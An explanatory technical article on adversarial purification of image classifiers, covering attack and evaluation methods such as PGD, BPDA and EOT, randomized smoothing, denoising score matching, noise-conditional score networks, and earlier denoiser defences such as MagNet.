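# Adversarial purification with score networks: removing attacks with a few denoising steps

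## What is adversarial purification, and how is it tested?

Adversarial purification defends an image classifier against deliberate tampering with its input images. A separate model, the purifier, alters each image before it reaches the classifier. The purifier is meant to remove whatever an attacker has added and leave the picture's content unchanged. *Adversarial Purification with Score-based Generative Models* (Yoon, Hwang and Lee, 2021) describes one such purifier, adaptive denoising purification (ADP), which uses a network trained to remove random noise.

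### Adversarial examples and their limits

A classifier g takes an image x, gives every possible class a score and answers with the class that scores highest. An adversarial example is an image x + δ that differs only slightly from a real image x with label y, and that the classifier nevertheless gets wrong. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, write the condition out as

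argmax_k g_k(x + δ) ≠ y, with ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε,

where every pixel value of x + δ must stay between 0 and 1. The limit ε and the norm that measures δ belong to the threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker may do and what the attacker knows. The ℓ∞ norm of δ is the largest change to any single value in the image. The ℓ2 norm is its ordinary Euclidean length.

Most experiments on purifiers use CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values in all. The usual ℓ∞ limit is 8/255, which lets the attacker change each value by up to 8 on the scale from 0 to 255. A common ℓ2 limit is 0.5, with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1. Moving all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives a perturbation of ℓ2 length 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit, while an attacker under the ℓ2 limit could shift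 a single value by 127 if it left the rest unchanged. The two limits allow quite different changes, so a defence that holds under one may well fail under the other.

Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked test images that the classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it gets right under a stated attack within a stated limit.

### Training against attacks, or cleaning the input

The standard defence is adversarial training, which changes the classifier itself. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set it up as a contest between two optimisations:

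min over θ of E[ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximisation searches for the perturbation that most increases the loss L, which grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. The outer minimisation adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce that loss. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it on CIFAR-10 with seven gradient steps per image.

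Adversarial training makes classifiers more robust to attacks but lowers their clean accuracy. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) collected 98 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, all tested at the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. They averaged 87.49% clean and 53.44% robust accuracy. The highest robust accuracy was 75.28%, from a model with 93.6% clean accuracy. On average, the models' clean accuracy was 7.59 points lower than that of ordinarily trained networks of the same or a closely related design. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) also point out that the defender has to choose the attack method before training, and the resulting network may remain vulnerable to attacks it wasn't trained on.

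Purification places a purifier f in front of an unchanged classifier g, so the defended system computes g(f(x)). The purifier usually learns from clean images alone, separately from the classifier and without class labels, which is why Yoon and colleagues expect it to reduce clean accuracy less than adversarial training does. Purification is attractive to anyone who already has a good classifier in use, because they don't need to retrain it or predict the attack.

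A purifier also alters images that haven't been attacked, and may remove detail that the classifier needs. Purification is slow as well. The nine test-time defences that Croce and colleagues examined, most of them purifiers, took between 2 and 518 times as long per image as the classifier alone. It is also hard to test, because a proper attack must account for the purifier as well as the classifier.

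### Attacks, from the least informed attacker to the best informed

Lee and Kim classify attackers by what they know about the system. A black-box attacker cannot see the internals of the classifier or the purifier. A white-box attacker knows the design and weights of both, and a grey-box attacker knows only part of this. If the defence uses random numbers, even a white-box attacker normally knows only their distribution, not the values drawn.

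Most of the attacks build on projected gradient descent (PGD). Starting from the image, or from a random point near it, the attacker repeats

x_{i+1} = Π( x_i + α · sign ∇L(g(x_i), y) ).

The gradient ∇L shows which way to move each pixel value to raise the loss. The sign function keeps only the direction, so every value moves by the same small amount α. The projection Π then pulls the result back inside the permitted limit. A single large step of this kind is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM).

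The crudest test of a purifier runs PGD on the classifier alone and then feeds the result to the defended system. Yoon and colleagues call this a preprocessor-blind attack and rate it the weakest on their list. It measures how well the purifier removes perturbations that were designed without considering a purifier. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) explain that a good result on this test means little because the defended system may have many weaknesses that differ from the bare classifier's. They report a model whose accuracy hardly changed under such a transferred attack, although its true robust accuracy was zero.

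An attacker who can query the whole defended system, but cannot look inside it, can estimate the gradient from its outputs. Uesato and colleagues use simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) for this. The attacker draws a random vector v whose entries are all +1 or −1, measures the loss a little way along v and a little way in the opposite direction, and forms

[ L(x + cv) − L(x − cv) ] / (2c) · v

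for a small constant c. One such estimate is very noisy. Averaged over many random vectors, though, the estimates approach the gradient, because the contributions of the other pixels cancel. The method is expensive in queries (Yoon and colleagues used 1,280 samples in their tests), but it depends on measured changes in the loss over a finite distance and so can succeed where the exact local gradient is useless. Under these stronger attacks the robust accuracy of PixelDefend, an early purifier, fell from 75% to below 10%.

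In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, and found that seven owed their apparent strength to gradients that an attacker could not follow. Some of these defences contained operations with no usable derivative, some were random, and some ran so many network evaluations in a row that the gradient vanished or exploded. A purifier that adds noise and then applies a network repeatedly can easily have both of the last two problems. Athalye and colleagues designed attacks to get around these problems, and broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partially.

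Their tool for missing or broken derivatives is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real purifier forwards, then substitutes something simpler when computing the gradient backwards. By the chain rule, the true gradient of the loss is

J_f(x)ᵀ ∇L(g(z), y), taken at z = f(x),

where the matrix J_f records how each output value of the purifier responds to each input value. BPDA usually replaces J_f with the identity matrix, on the grounds that a purifier returns an image close to the one it received. So the attacker evaluates the classifier's gradient at the purified image and applies it to the original. This is cheap and often good enough. But closeness of f(x) to x does not make the derivatives close. An ideal purifier would return the same picture whatever small perturbation went in, and in those directions its true derivative would be 0, where BPDA assumes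 1. Croce and colleagues warn that the approximation can be weak for procedures with many iterations.

Attackers use expectation over transformation (EOT) against randomised defences. They run the defence many times on the same input, average the gradients and take a step along the average, because the gradient from a single run may help only for that draw of noise. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced EOT to make physical objects that fool a classifier from a range of viewpoints. EOT can be combined with other attacks, so papers report combinations such as BPDA+EOT or PGD+EOT.

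The full-gradient attack drops the approximation and differentiates all of g(f(x)). It is the natural white-box attack on a purifier whose steps are all differentiable. Memory was long the obstacle, because ordinary backpropagation stores the intermediate results of every purification step. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, avoid this with checkpointing. They keep only the intermediate images and the noise draws, then recompute each step when the backward pass reaches it. This takes more computing time, but the memory for the gradient calculation no longer grows with the number of steps. Coding mistakes can still spoil the attack. *TARO* (2026) describes how an evaluation of the purifier CLIPure cut part of the link between the input and the purification update. The defence looked robust because the attacker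 received an incomplete gradient.

AutoAttack is a standard package of four attacks and adds no new level of access. Croce and Hein (2020) introduced it in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* to keep poor tuning from weakening the test. Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that halve their own step size when progress stalls. One of them uses a loss that does not depend on the scale of the classifier's scores, because cross-entropy loss can have a zero gradient when a classifier is very confident. The other two attacks are FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, and Square Attack, a random search that needs no gradients. An image counts as broken if any of the four succeeds. Croce and Hein tested 49 published deterministic models and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported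 for 48 of them, including 13 where it was more than ten points lower.

AutoAttack does less well against purifiers. Lee and Kim compared it with PGD+EOT on two purifiers at the 8/255 limit, and PGD+EOT pushed robust accuracy 17 points lower on one and 26 points lower on the other. Recent papers have adjusted their tests. *AMRM-Pure* (2026), for example, tests its purifier with 200 PGD steps, 20 EOT samples per step and exact gradients, and keeps AutoAttack for comparisons with adversarial training.

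### Why a reported robust accuracy is an upper bound

Suppose a defended system correctly classifies ten test images when nobody attacks. Attack A finds adversarial examples for images 1, 2, 3 and 4, so a paper that uses only A reports a robust accuracy of 60%. Attack B succeeds on images 3, 4 and 5, which gives 70%. Counting an image as lost if either attack breaks it gives 50%. If image 6 also has an adversarial example within the limit that neither attack found, the true robust accuracy is at most 40%. A failed attack doesn't prove that an image is robust, because a better search might have succeeded.

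The measured accuracy of real networks also depends on how strong the attack is. Mądry and colleagues found that one CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps. Croce and Hein later tested a CIFAR-10 model from the same group with a reported robust accuracy of 47.04%. Its accuracy was 44.75%, 44.28%, 44.75% and 53.10% under the four parts of AutoAttack run separately, and 44.04% under all four together. On a test set of 10,000 images, the combined attack therefore fooled the model on 24 more images than the best single attack. The gap can be far larger for a purifier. ADP's robust accuracy fell from a reported 69.71% to 33.7% when Croce and colleagues attacked it with full gradients.

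Random defences can also cause the opposite error. A purifier that draws fresh noise on each run may fail on some runs and succeed on others with the same image, so an evaluator who stops at the first failure will overstate the attack's success. Du and colleagues therefore save the attacked images, purify and classify each one many times independently, and take the average prediction as the system's answer.

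An attack's results can't prove that the attack was strong, so evaluators look for signs that it was weak. Athalye and colleagues list several, such as one-step attacks succeeding more often than iterative ones, or black-box attacks succeeding more often than white-box attacks, which have strictly more information. An attack with no limit on the perturbation should reduce accuracy to zero, and if it doesn't, the attack is faulty.

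### Randomized smoothing

A guarantee from below requires a proof, and randomized smoothing supplies one for the ℓ2 norm. The idea is to classify many noisy copies of an image and answer with the most frequent class. In the formulation of Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, one starts from any base classifier h and adds Gaussian noise η with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. The smoothed classifier returns the class c with the largest probability P(h(x + η) = c). Let p_A be the probability of that class and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues prove that no perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

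R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can change the smoothed classifier's answer. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, which turns a probability into a number of standard deviations.

With two classes, p_B is 1 − p_A, and the formula simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). The proof finds the worst case for a given shift δ among all base classifiers that have probability p_A at x. This worst-case classifier has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, and the shift lowers its probability of the correct class to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ). The correct class keeps its majority exactly when this probability is above one half, which means ‖δ‖ is below σΦ⁻¹(p_A). The bound is tight, meaning that nobody can certify a larger radius without knowing more about h.

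For example, suppose σ = 0.25 and the base classifier picks the right class on 90% of noisy copies and one other class on the remaining 10%. Then Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28, Φ⁻¹(0.1) = −1.28, and R = 0.125 × 2.56 = 0.32. With a split of 99% to 1%, R would be 0.58. In practice, one can only estimate these probabilities by sampling, so the certificate uses a cautious lower estimate of p_A and holds with high probability rather than certainty.

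More noise allows a larger radius but makes images harder to recognise. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images at radius 0.5 with a classifier whose clean accuracy was 67%. At radius 3.0, they certified 12%, and clean accuracy was 44%.

The theorem holds for any h, including a purifier followed by a classifier. But its guarantee covers an ℓ2 ball, and the usual CIFAR-10 attack has an ℓ∞ limit. R would have to be at least 1.74 for the ball to contain every perturbation of up to 8/255 per value. At σ = 0.25, the base classifier would then have to misclassify fewer than two in a trillion noisy copies.

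## How does a network trained to remove noise learn which way clean images lie?

The network inside a purifier such as ADP trains on clean images with random noise added. It learns the score, a vector at every point in the space of images that shows which small changes would make an image more probable. (These scores are unrelated to the ones a classifier gives to its classes.)

### The score needs no normalising constant

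A CIFAR-10 image is a point in a space of D = 3,072 dimensions. Suppose that photographs follow some probability density p(x) on this space. The score is the gradient of the log-density with respect to the image,

∇ log p(x).

The score of a density p has one entry for each pixel value and points in the direction in which log p rises fastest. For a Gaussian density with mean μ and variance v in every direction, the score is −(x − μ)/v, which points towards the mean and grows with distance from it.

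The density itself is much harder to learn. A network can easily assign a positive number q(x) to every image, but a density has to integrate to 1, so p(x) = q(x)/Z, where the normalising constant Z is the integral of q over all possible images. Hyvärinen (2005) points out in *Estimation of Non-Normalized Statistical Models by Score Matching* that computing such an integral numerically is practically impossible in more than a few dimensions. The score avoids this problem because log p(x) = log q(x) − log Z, and Z is the same for every image. The gradient of log Z is therefore zero, and ∇ log p(x) = ∇ log q(x).

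The score therefore describes how probability changes near an image, not how probable the image is in absolute terms. That is enough for a purifier that moves an image a short distance.

### Score matching and its costly term

The obvious way to train a network s(x) to output the score is to minimise the average squared error

J = ½ E‖s(x) − ∇ log p(x)‖²,

with the average taken over the data. But nobody knows ∇ log p(x) for photographs. Hyvärinen showed that it drops out of the problem. Expanding the square gives three terms. The term ½‖∇ log p(x)‖² does not depend on the network, so training can ignore it. The term ½‖s(x)‖² is easy to average over training images. Only the cross term −E[s(x)ᵀ∇ log p(x)] still contains the unknown score. Because p∇ log p = ∇p, the cross term equals −∫ s(x)ᵀ∇p(x) dx, and integration by parts moves the derivative from p to s. If p(x)s(x) goes to zero far from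 the data, this leaves

J = E[ ½‖s(x)‖² + tr(∇s(x)) ] + constant.

The trace tr(∇s) is the sum of ∂sᵢ/∂xᵢ over all D pixel values. In this form, the objective needs only the network and a set of training images.

The two terms oppose each other. The first is smallest when the score is zero at every training image, as it is for a completely flat density. The second decreases as the score falls more steeply through each training image, which favors a density with a sharp peak there. For one-dimensional data with mean μ and variance v, take the model s(x) = −m(x − μ). The objective is then ½m²v − m, which is smallest at m = 1/v, the correct value for a Gaussian.

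The trace makes this method impractical for large networks. One backward pass gives the derivatives of a single output with respect to all the inputs, so computing the trace exactly takes one pass per output, or 3,072 passes per CIFAR-10 image at each training step. Sliced score matching estimates the trace from random projections instead. *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution* (Song and Ermon, 2019) reports that this still takes around four times as much computation as the denoising method it uses.

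### Vincent's denoising version

Pascal Vincent removed the trace in 2011 by changing the target from the score of the data to the score of noisy data. Take a clean image x, draw a noisy copy x̃ from a noise distribution p(x̃|x), and let

p_σ(x̃) = ∫ p(x̃|x) p(x) dx

be the density of all noisy images. In this notation σ is the strength of the noise. Vincent proved that matching the score of p_σ has the same solution as minimising

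½ E‖s(x̃) − ∇ log p(x̃|x)‖²,

where all gradients are taken with respect to x̃. The target now comes from the noise distribution, which the experimenter chose and can write down.

Thickstun, in *Denoising Autoencoders*, a set of lecture notes, gives a short proof. Both objectives contain the term ½‖s(x̃)‖², averaged over the same noisy images, so only their cross terms need comparing. Starting from the unknown score,

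E[s(x̃)ᵀ∇ log p_σ(x̃)] = ∫ s(x̃)ᵀ ∇p_σ(x̃) dx̃
= ∫∫ s(x̃)ᵀ p(x) ∇p(x̃|x) dx dx̃
= E[s(x̃)ᵀ∇ log p(x̃|x)].

The second line substitutes the definition of p_σ and moves the gradient inside the integral. The third line uses the identity ∇p(x̃|x) = p(x̃|x)∇ log p(x̃|x). The cross terms are equal, so the two objectives differ only by a constant that does not depend on the network.

With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ on every pixel value, ∇ log p(x̃|x) = −(x̃ − x)/σ², and the objective becomes

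½ E‖s(x̃) + (x̃ − x)/σ²‖² = (1/2σ⁴) E‖x̃ + σ²s(x̃) − x‖².

The right-hand side is the squared error of a denoiser. Denoising score matching (DSM) trains the network to bring x̃ + σ²s(x̃) close to the clean image x, and the network that minimizes this error has learned the score of the noisy data.

A denoising autoencoder is a network r that takes a noisy input and returns an estimate of the clean one. Setting r(x̃) = x̃ + σ²s(x̃) turns its squared-error loss into the DSM loss, apart from a constant factor. *Generalized Denoising Auto-Encoders as Generative Models* (Bengio, Yao and colleagues, 2013) credits Vincent with the first formal account of such networks as models of a probability distribution. *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution* (Alain and Bengio, 2012) extended the result by showing that when the noise is small, the difference r(x) − x is proportional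 to the score of the original data. So a denoising autoencoder trained with Gaussian noise also provides an estimate of the score.

### Tweedie's formula

The same relation follows from probability theory without any network. Differentiating p_σ(x̃) under the integral brings down a factor (x − x̃)/σ². Dividing by p_σ(x̃) then turns the integral into an average over all the clean images that could have produced x̃, weighted by how likely each one is. Rearranged, this reads

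E[x | x̃] = x̃ + σ²∇ log p_σ(x̃),

which is Tweedie's formula. Saremi and Srivastava (2020), in *Provable Robust Classification via Learned Smoothed Densities*, credit it to a 1961 paper by Miyasawa. It is exact for any distribution of clean images, as long as the noise is Gaussian with a known σ.

The left-hand side is the best possible guess of the clean image under squared error, but it is an average of plausible photographs and may not look like any of them.

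A dataset with only two "images", the numbers −1 and +1, makes this concrete. Both are equally common, and the noise has σ = 0.5. Someone observes y = 0.6 (y is a noisy number here, not a class label). The Gaussian centred on +1 has a relative height of exp(−0.4²/0.5) = 0.726 at that point, and the one centred on −1 has exp(−1.6²/0.5) = 0.006. So the original was +1 with probability 0.992, and the average is 0.992 − 0.008 = 0.984. For any y and σ, the same calculation gives

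E[x | y] = tanh(y/σ²).

Tweedie's formula then gives the score as (0.984 − 0.6)/0.25 ≈ 1.53. It is positive, so it points towards +1, and a step of σ² times the score moves y from 0.6 to 0.984.

The result changes greatly with the noise level, even though y stays at 0.6. The table's last column is the score multiplied by σ, the quantity ADP's network outputs.

| Noise σ | Estimate E[x given y = 0.6] | Score at 0.6 | σ × score |
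|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.000 | 40.0 | 4.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.984 | 1.53 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 0.537 | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| 2 | 0.149 | −0.11 | −0.23 |

At σ = 0.5, the noisy density has two humps, with peaks very close to −1 and +1. Once σ reaches 1, the humps merge into a single peak at 0, a value that never occurs in the data. At this and higher noise levels, the score points towards 0 from both sides, so following it from 0.6 leads away from the nearest data point. Saremi and Srivastava note that for two Gaussian clusters, the estimate collapses to the midpoint as σ goes to infinity. For photographs, the equivalent is a blur of many different pictures.

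### Why Song and Ermon train on many noise levels

Song and Ermon wanted to generate new images from the score. They used Langevin dynamics, a sampling procedure that repeats

x_t = x_{t−1} + α∇ log p(x_{t−1}) + √(2α) z_t,

where α is a small step size and z_t is fresh Gaussian noise. Without the noise term, this would climb to a nearby peak of the density and stay there. With it, the point keeps wandering. If the steps are small enough and there are enough of them, it visits images in proportion to their probability.

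In 2019, Song and Ermon found that learning the score of the original data fails. Photographs probably occupy a thin, lower-dimensional surface in the space of all pixel values. Off that surface the density is zero, so its logarithm has no gradient. When they applied sliced score matching to unaltered CIFAR-10 images, the training loss fell at first and then fluctuated irregularly. It converged when they added Gaussian noise with σ = 0.01, which people can hardly see.

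Such weak noise also never moves a training image far from where it started, so the network has no examples in the empty regions between photographs and its output there is unreliable. Song and Ermon showed this with two Gaussian clusters in the plane, where the learned score was accurate only close to the cluster centres. When they trained their image generator only at σ = 0.01, it produced no reasonable pictures. Strong noise fills the empty regions with training examples, but it also merges the data, as in the bottom rows of the table.

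A noise-conditional score network (NCSN) is a single network trained on a range of noise levels. Generating an image starts with Langevin dynamics at the strongest level. The result becomes the starting point for the next level down, and so on to the weakest. The training loss is a weighted sum of the DSM losses at the different levels. The score is larger when the noise is weaker, with a length roughly proportional to 1/σ, so without weights the loss at σ = 0.01 would be about 10,000 times the loss at σ = 1. Multiplying each loss by σ² brings them to a similar size.

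The 2019 network used ten noise levels, from σ = 1 down to 0.01, for pixel values between 0 and 1. In *Improved Techniques for Training Score-Based Generative Models*, Song and Ermon (2020) replaced this choice with rules based on simple mathematical models. One rule sets the strongest noise to about the greatest distance between any two training images, which is around 50 for CIFAR-10, because otherwise the sampler can't move from the area around one image to the area around another. They tested this on a mixture of 10,000 Gaussians, each centred on a CIFAR-10 test image, whose score they could compute exactly. The average distance between samples was 10.12 when sampling started at σ = 1 and 18.65 when it started at σ = 50, compared with 17.78 between the real images.

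The spacing between noise levels follows from the geometry of high-dimensional noise. Gaussian noise in D dimensions almost always has a length close to σ√D, with a spread of only about σ/√2. For CIFAR-10, the length is 55.4σ give or take 0.7σ, so the noise lies in a thin shell. If two neighbouring levels are too far apart, their shells do not overlap, and an image leaving one level arrives in a region that the next level's training never covered. In 2019, Song and Ermon used ten levels, with neighbours differing by a factor of about 1.67, and the overlap was zero to within numerical precision. They later chose a constant ratio that gives an overlap of about one half, which led to 232 levels for CIFAR-10.

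Yoon and colleagues followed these rules for ADP. They trained their CIFAR-10 network on 232 noise levels, from σ = 50 down to 0.008454, for 300,000 iterations with 128 images each. Neighbouring levels differ by a little under 4%. The weakest noise changes a pixel value by about 2 on a scale from 0 to 255, while the strongest hides the picture completely. About 105 of the levels have a σ of 1 or more. They help to generate varied pictures from nothing, but are of little use in a purifier, which starts from a recognisable photograph. The weaker levels are more relevant. An ℓ∞ attack that shifts every pixel value by 8/255 has the same length as typical Gaussian noise with σ = 0.031, and 35 of the levels are weaker than that.

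Sampling with the 2020 network takes five Langevin steps at each of the 232 levels, or 1,160 steps per image. Song and Ermon then add a final step that applies Tweedie's formula without adding fresh noise. This step hardly changes how the images look, but it reduced their FID, a statistical measure of the difference between generated and real images, from 31.75 to 10.87. FID compares images through the features of another neural network, so noise that people can't see may still strongly affect a network. A purifier's output also goes to a network, so small residues of noise may matter there too.

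### The raw output of NCSNv2 is σ times the score

The 2019 network took σ as an input and kept a separate set of parameters for every noise level in its normalisation layers. With hundreds of levels, this would take a lot of memory. The 2020 version, NCSNv2, uses a network that receives only the image. Its output is divided by σ afterwards:

s(x, σ) = s(x)/σ.

Here s(x, σ) is the estimated score at noise level σ. From now on, s(x), with one argument, is the network's raw output before the division. Yoon and colleagues adopted this form for ADP.

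Putting this form into the weighted loss shows what the raw output means. At level σ, the loss is

½ E‖σ s(x̃, σ) + (x̃ − x)/σ‖² = ½ E‖s(x̃) + z‖²,

where z = (x̃ − x)/σ is the added noise measured in units of its own standard deviation. The explicit σ has cancelled. At every level, then, training pushes the raw output towards −z, and the relations to remember are

s(x̃) ≈ σ∇ log p_σ(x̃) and E[x | x̃] ≈ x̃ + σ s(x̃).

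Removing the noise takes a step of σ² times the score, or σ times the raw output. With σ = 0.25, the noise has a length of about 13.9, the score about 222 and the raw output about 55. With σ = 0.01, the noise has a length of 0.55 and the score about 5,540, while the raw output is still about 55. These lengths assume that the network can separate nearly all of the noise from the picture. Where it can't, the score and the raw output are shorter. The raw output therefore gives the direction of the clean image, but for Gaussian noise its length barely depends on how far away that image is. To choose a step size, a purifier needs an estimate of σ from another source.

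It may seem odd that a network can work without σ as an input. In the two-point example it couldn't do so exactly, because the correct raw output at y = 0.6 ranges from 4.00 to −0.23 depending on the noise level. Trained on several levels at once, the best single answer under squared error is the average

s(x̃) = Σᵢ P(σᵢ | x̃) · σᵢ∇ log p_σᵢ(x̃),

in which each level counts according to how likely it is to have produced x̃. A real image has 3,072 values, however, and the graininess of the picture shows how strong the noise is. The length of Gaussian noise in that many dimensions varies by only about 1.3%, so the average should be dominated by a few neighbouring levels whose σ is close to the true one. Song and Ermon found that the simpler network reached a training loss similar to that of the older design and generated better samples.

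### Perturbations that are not Gaussian

The derivations assume a clean image plus Gaussian noise, but an adversarial perturbation is neither random nor independent of the image. An attack that shifts every pixel value by 8/255 has a length of 1.74, all along one direction. Gaussian noise of the same length typically has a component of only about 0.031 along any direction fixed in advance. To reproduce the attack, training noise of that strength would need a component along the attack's direction 55 standard deviations from its mean. The DSM loss averages over the noisy images produced in training, so the network can make a large error at the attacked image with almost no effect on the loss.

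A network may still do well on kinds of input it was not trained on, and Yoon and colleagues conjecture that removing an attack is similar enough to removing noise for DSM to be a good choice. They tested their purifier on CIFAR-10-C, a copy of the CIFAR-10 test set with 15 kinds of ordinary damage. They ran it in front of a normally trained classifier and added no further noise to the images. Purification raised average accuracy from 42.37% to 84.58% on images with Gaussian, shot and impulse noise. It made almost no difference on blurred images (72.74% to 73.12%), weather effects such as fog and snow (86.23% to 86.39%), or digital damage such as JPEG compression (78.83% to 78.89%). Two of the three kinds of noise are not Gaussian, so the purifier can handle some noise it was not trained on, but it apparently does not help with damage that looks nothing like its training noise.

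Yoon and colleagues also trained a network on images that they distorted with AugMix, a standard mixture of image alterations, before adding Gaussian noise. This raised accuracy by a further 1.3 to 2.9 points in each of the four groups. However, CIFAR-10-C contains no attacks, and an attacker can search for the inputs on which the network's estimate is worst.

Errors in the learned score can also make a purifier stop in the wrong place. A method that follows the score stops where the score is zero. Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues (2026) warn in *PurSAMERE* that this point may be a saddle of the density, which is a peak in some directions and a valley in others, or a zero that exists only because of the network's errors.

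Even a perfect score would not guarantee the right class. In the two-point example with σ = 0.5, suppose an attacker moves a data point from −1 to +0.1. The estimate of the clean value is then tanh(0.4) = 0.38 and the score is positive, so a purifier that follows it will move the point to +1. This happens because the score is calculated as if random noise had displaced the point, in which case +1 is the more likely origin.

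## What did earlier learned denoisers do, and what did score networks change?

Seven years before ADP, researchers were already putting denoising autoencoders in front of classifiers as purifiers. They later tried denoisers trained on attacks, generative models of clean images, and autoencoders combined with detectors. Most of these purifiers worked only against attackers who didn't take them into account. By 2020, researchers were also using denoisers to estimate scores and to improve randomized smoothing. ADP used ideas from all of this work.

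### Autoencoders trained on attacks and on random noise

Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, tested four small classifiers on MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits. The classifiers misclassified at most 2% of clean test images but nearly all of the attacked ones. Applying the heavier of two blurs to the images reduced a convolutional network's error on attacked images from 100% to 43.8%, but raised its error on clean images from 0.9% to 4.0%.

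Gu and Rigazio did far better with an autoencoder trained to turn attacked images back into the originals and leave clean images unchanged. The error on new attacked images was between 2.2% and 2.7% when the training attacks came from the same classifier, and at most 9.2% when they came from a different one.

They also trained a denoising autoencoder only on images with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.1 added to every pixel. With this network in front, the classifiers got between 4.9% and 11.5% of attacked images wrong. Training with σ = 0.5 instead gave error rates of 10.0% to 16.3%. So a network trained to remove random noise could also remove most adversarial perturbations, as long as the attacker had targeted only the classifier. This is early support for ADP's conjecture that removing an attack is similar enough to removing noise for a denoiser to do both.

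However, an autoencoder followed by a classifier is just a longer network, and an attacker can backpropagate through all of it. When Gu and Rigazio did this, they found that the autoencoder made the system easier to attack. By their measure, the average distortion needed to fool the convolutional network fell from 0.095 without the autoencoder to 0.038 with it. They suggest that the autoencoder has blind spots because its training ignores the classification task. They found the same weakness with the denoising autoencoder, and recommended training the whole system together. In their own attempt, they penalised each layer of the classifier for reacting strongly to small changes in its input. This raised the distortion needed to fool the smallest network from 0.084 to 0.107, but also raised its error on clean images from 1.8% to 2.3%.

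### MagNet

Meng and Chen (2017) designed *MagNet* to defend a classifier without changing it or using attacks in training. They assumed that clean images lie on or near a thin surface in the space of all images. MagNet's reformer is an autoencoder that moves an image towards this surface. Its detectors reject images that seem too far from the surface for the reformer to repair.

For CIFAR-10, Meng and Chen trained a small autoencoder with three convolutional layers to remove Gaussian noise of σ = 0.025. A network that learned this task perfectly would output x + σ²∇ log p_σ(x), which is a single score step whose size is fixed by the training noise. This noise has an L2 norm of about 1.39, less than the 1.74 of an attack that shifts every value by 8/255.

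One detector measures how much the autoencoder changes the image. Two others compare the classifier's output probabilities before and after the reformer processes the image, because a small change to an adversarial example may shift those probabilities considerably. Meng and Chen set the thresholds so that each detector would reject at most 0.5% or 1% of clean validation images.

MagNet lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 90.6% to 86.8%. It raised accuracy from 0% to 93.7% against the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that changes the classifier's prediction. Meng and Chen counted a rejected attack as a success for the defence, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the robust accuracy of a purification method that can't reject inputs. The attacker in this test also knew about the classifier but not the defence. When Meng and Chen ran the attack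 on the reformer and classifier together, every adversarial example succeeded.

They thought that a defence against such a well-informed attacker was out of reach, and tried to keep the attacker guessing instead. They trained eight autoencoders with a loss that rewarded differences between them,

Σᵢ MSE(x, aeᵢ(x)) − α Σᵢ MSE(aeᵢ(x), average of all eight outputs),

where MSE is the mean squared error and α was 0.2. The defender picked one of the eight at random for use as the reformer. Adversarial examples built for one autoencoder reduced accuracy to about zero if the defender happened to pick the same one, and otherwise left it between 90.5% and 94.1%. Overall accuracy was about 81%. That is almost exactly seven eighths of 92.5%, so what protected the system was the attacker's having prepared for only one autoencoder out of eight.

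Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, prepared for many at once. They didn't know the defender's autoencoders, so they trained 32 of their own and searched for an image x′ that minimised

‖x′ − x‖² + c · Σⱼ (classifier loss after reformer j) + d · Σⱼ (loss of detector j),

where c and d are weights. Summing over possible reformers is the same idea as EOT. The resulting images also fooled the defender's autoencoders, with a success rate of 99% on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10. The average ℓ2 perturbation on CIFAR-10 was 0.45, compared with 0.30 for the undefended classifier. MagNet therefore made the attacker's changes about half as large again, but it didn't prevent them.

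According to *On The Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* (2018), MagNet is less effective against attacks that keep the ℓ1 norm (the total size of all the changes) small, even if the attacker is unaware of MagNet.

Carlini and Wagner also broke APE-GAN, a similar purifier trained on FGSM attacks. They found that the purifier enlarged their perturbations. The attacked images were an average distance of 4.3 from the originals before purification and 5.8 after it. A similar effect may explain why Gu and Rigazio could use smaller perturbations once an autoencoder was in place.

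### A denoiser trained through the classifier

In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) used the larger photographs of ImageNet. They attacked 30,000 training images in seven ways, with limits of up to 16/255, to produce 210,000 attacked images. They first trained a denoiser to bring each attacked image close to the original, pixel by pixel.

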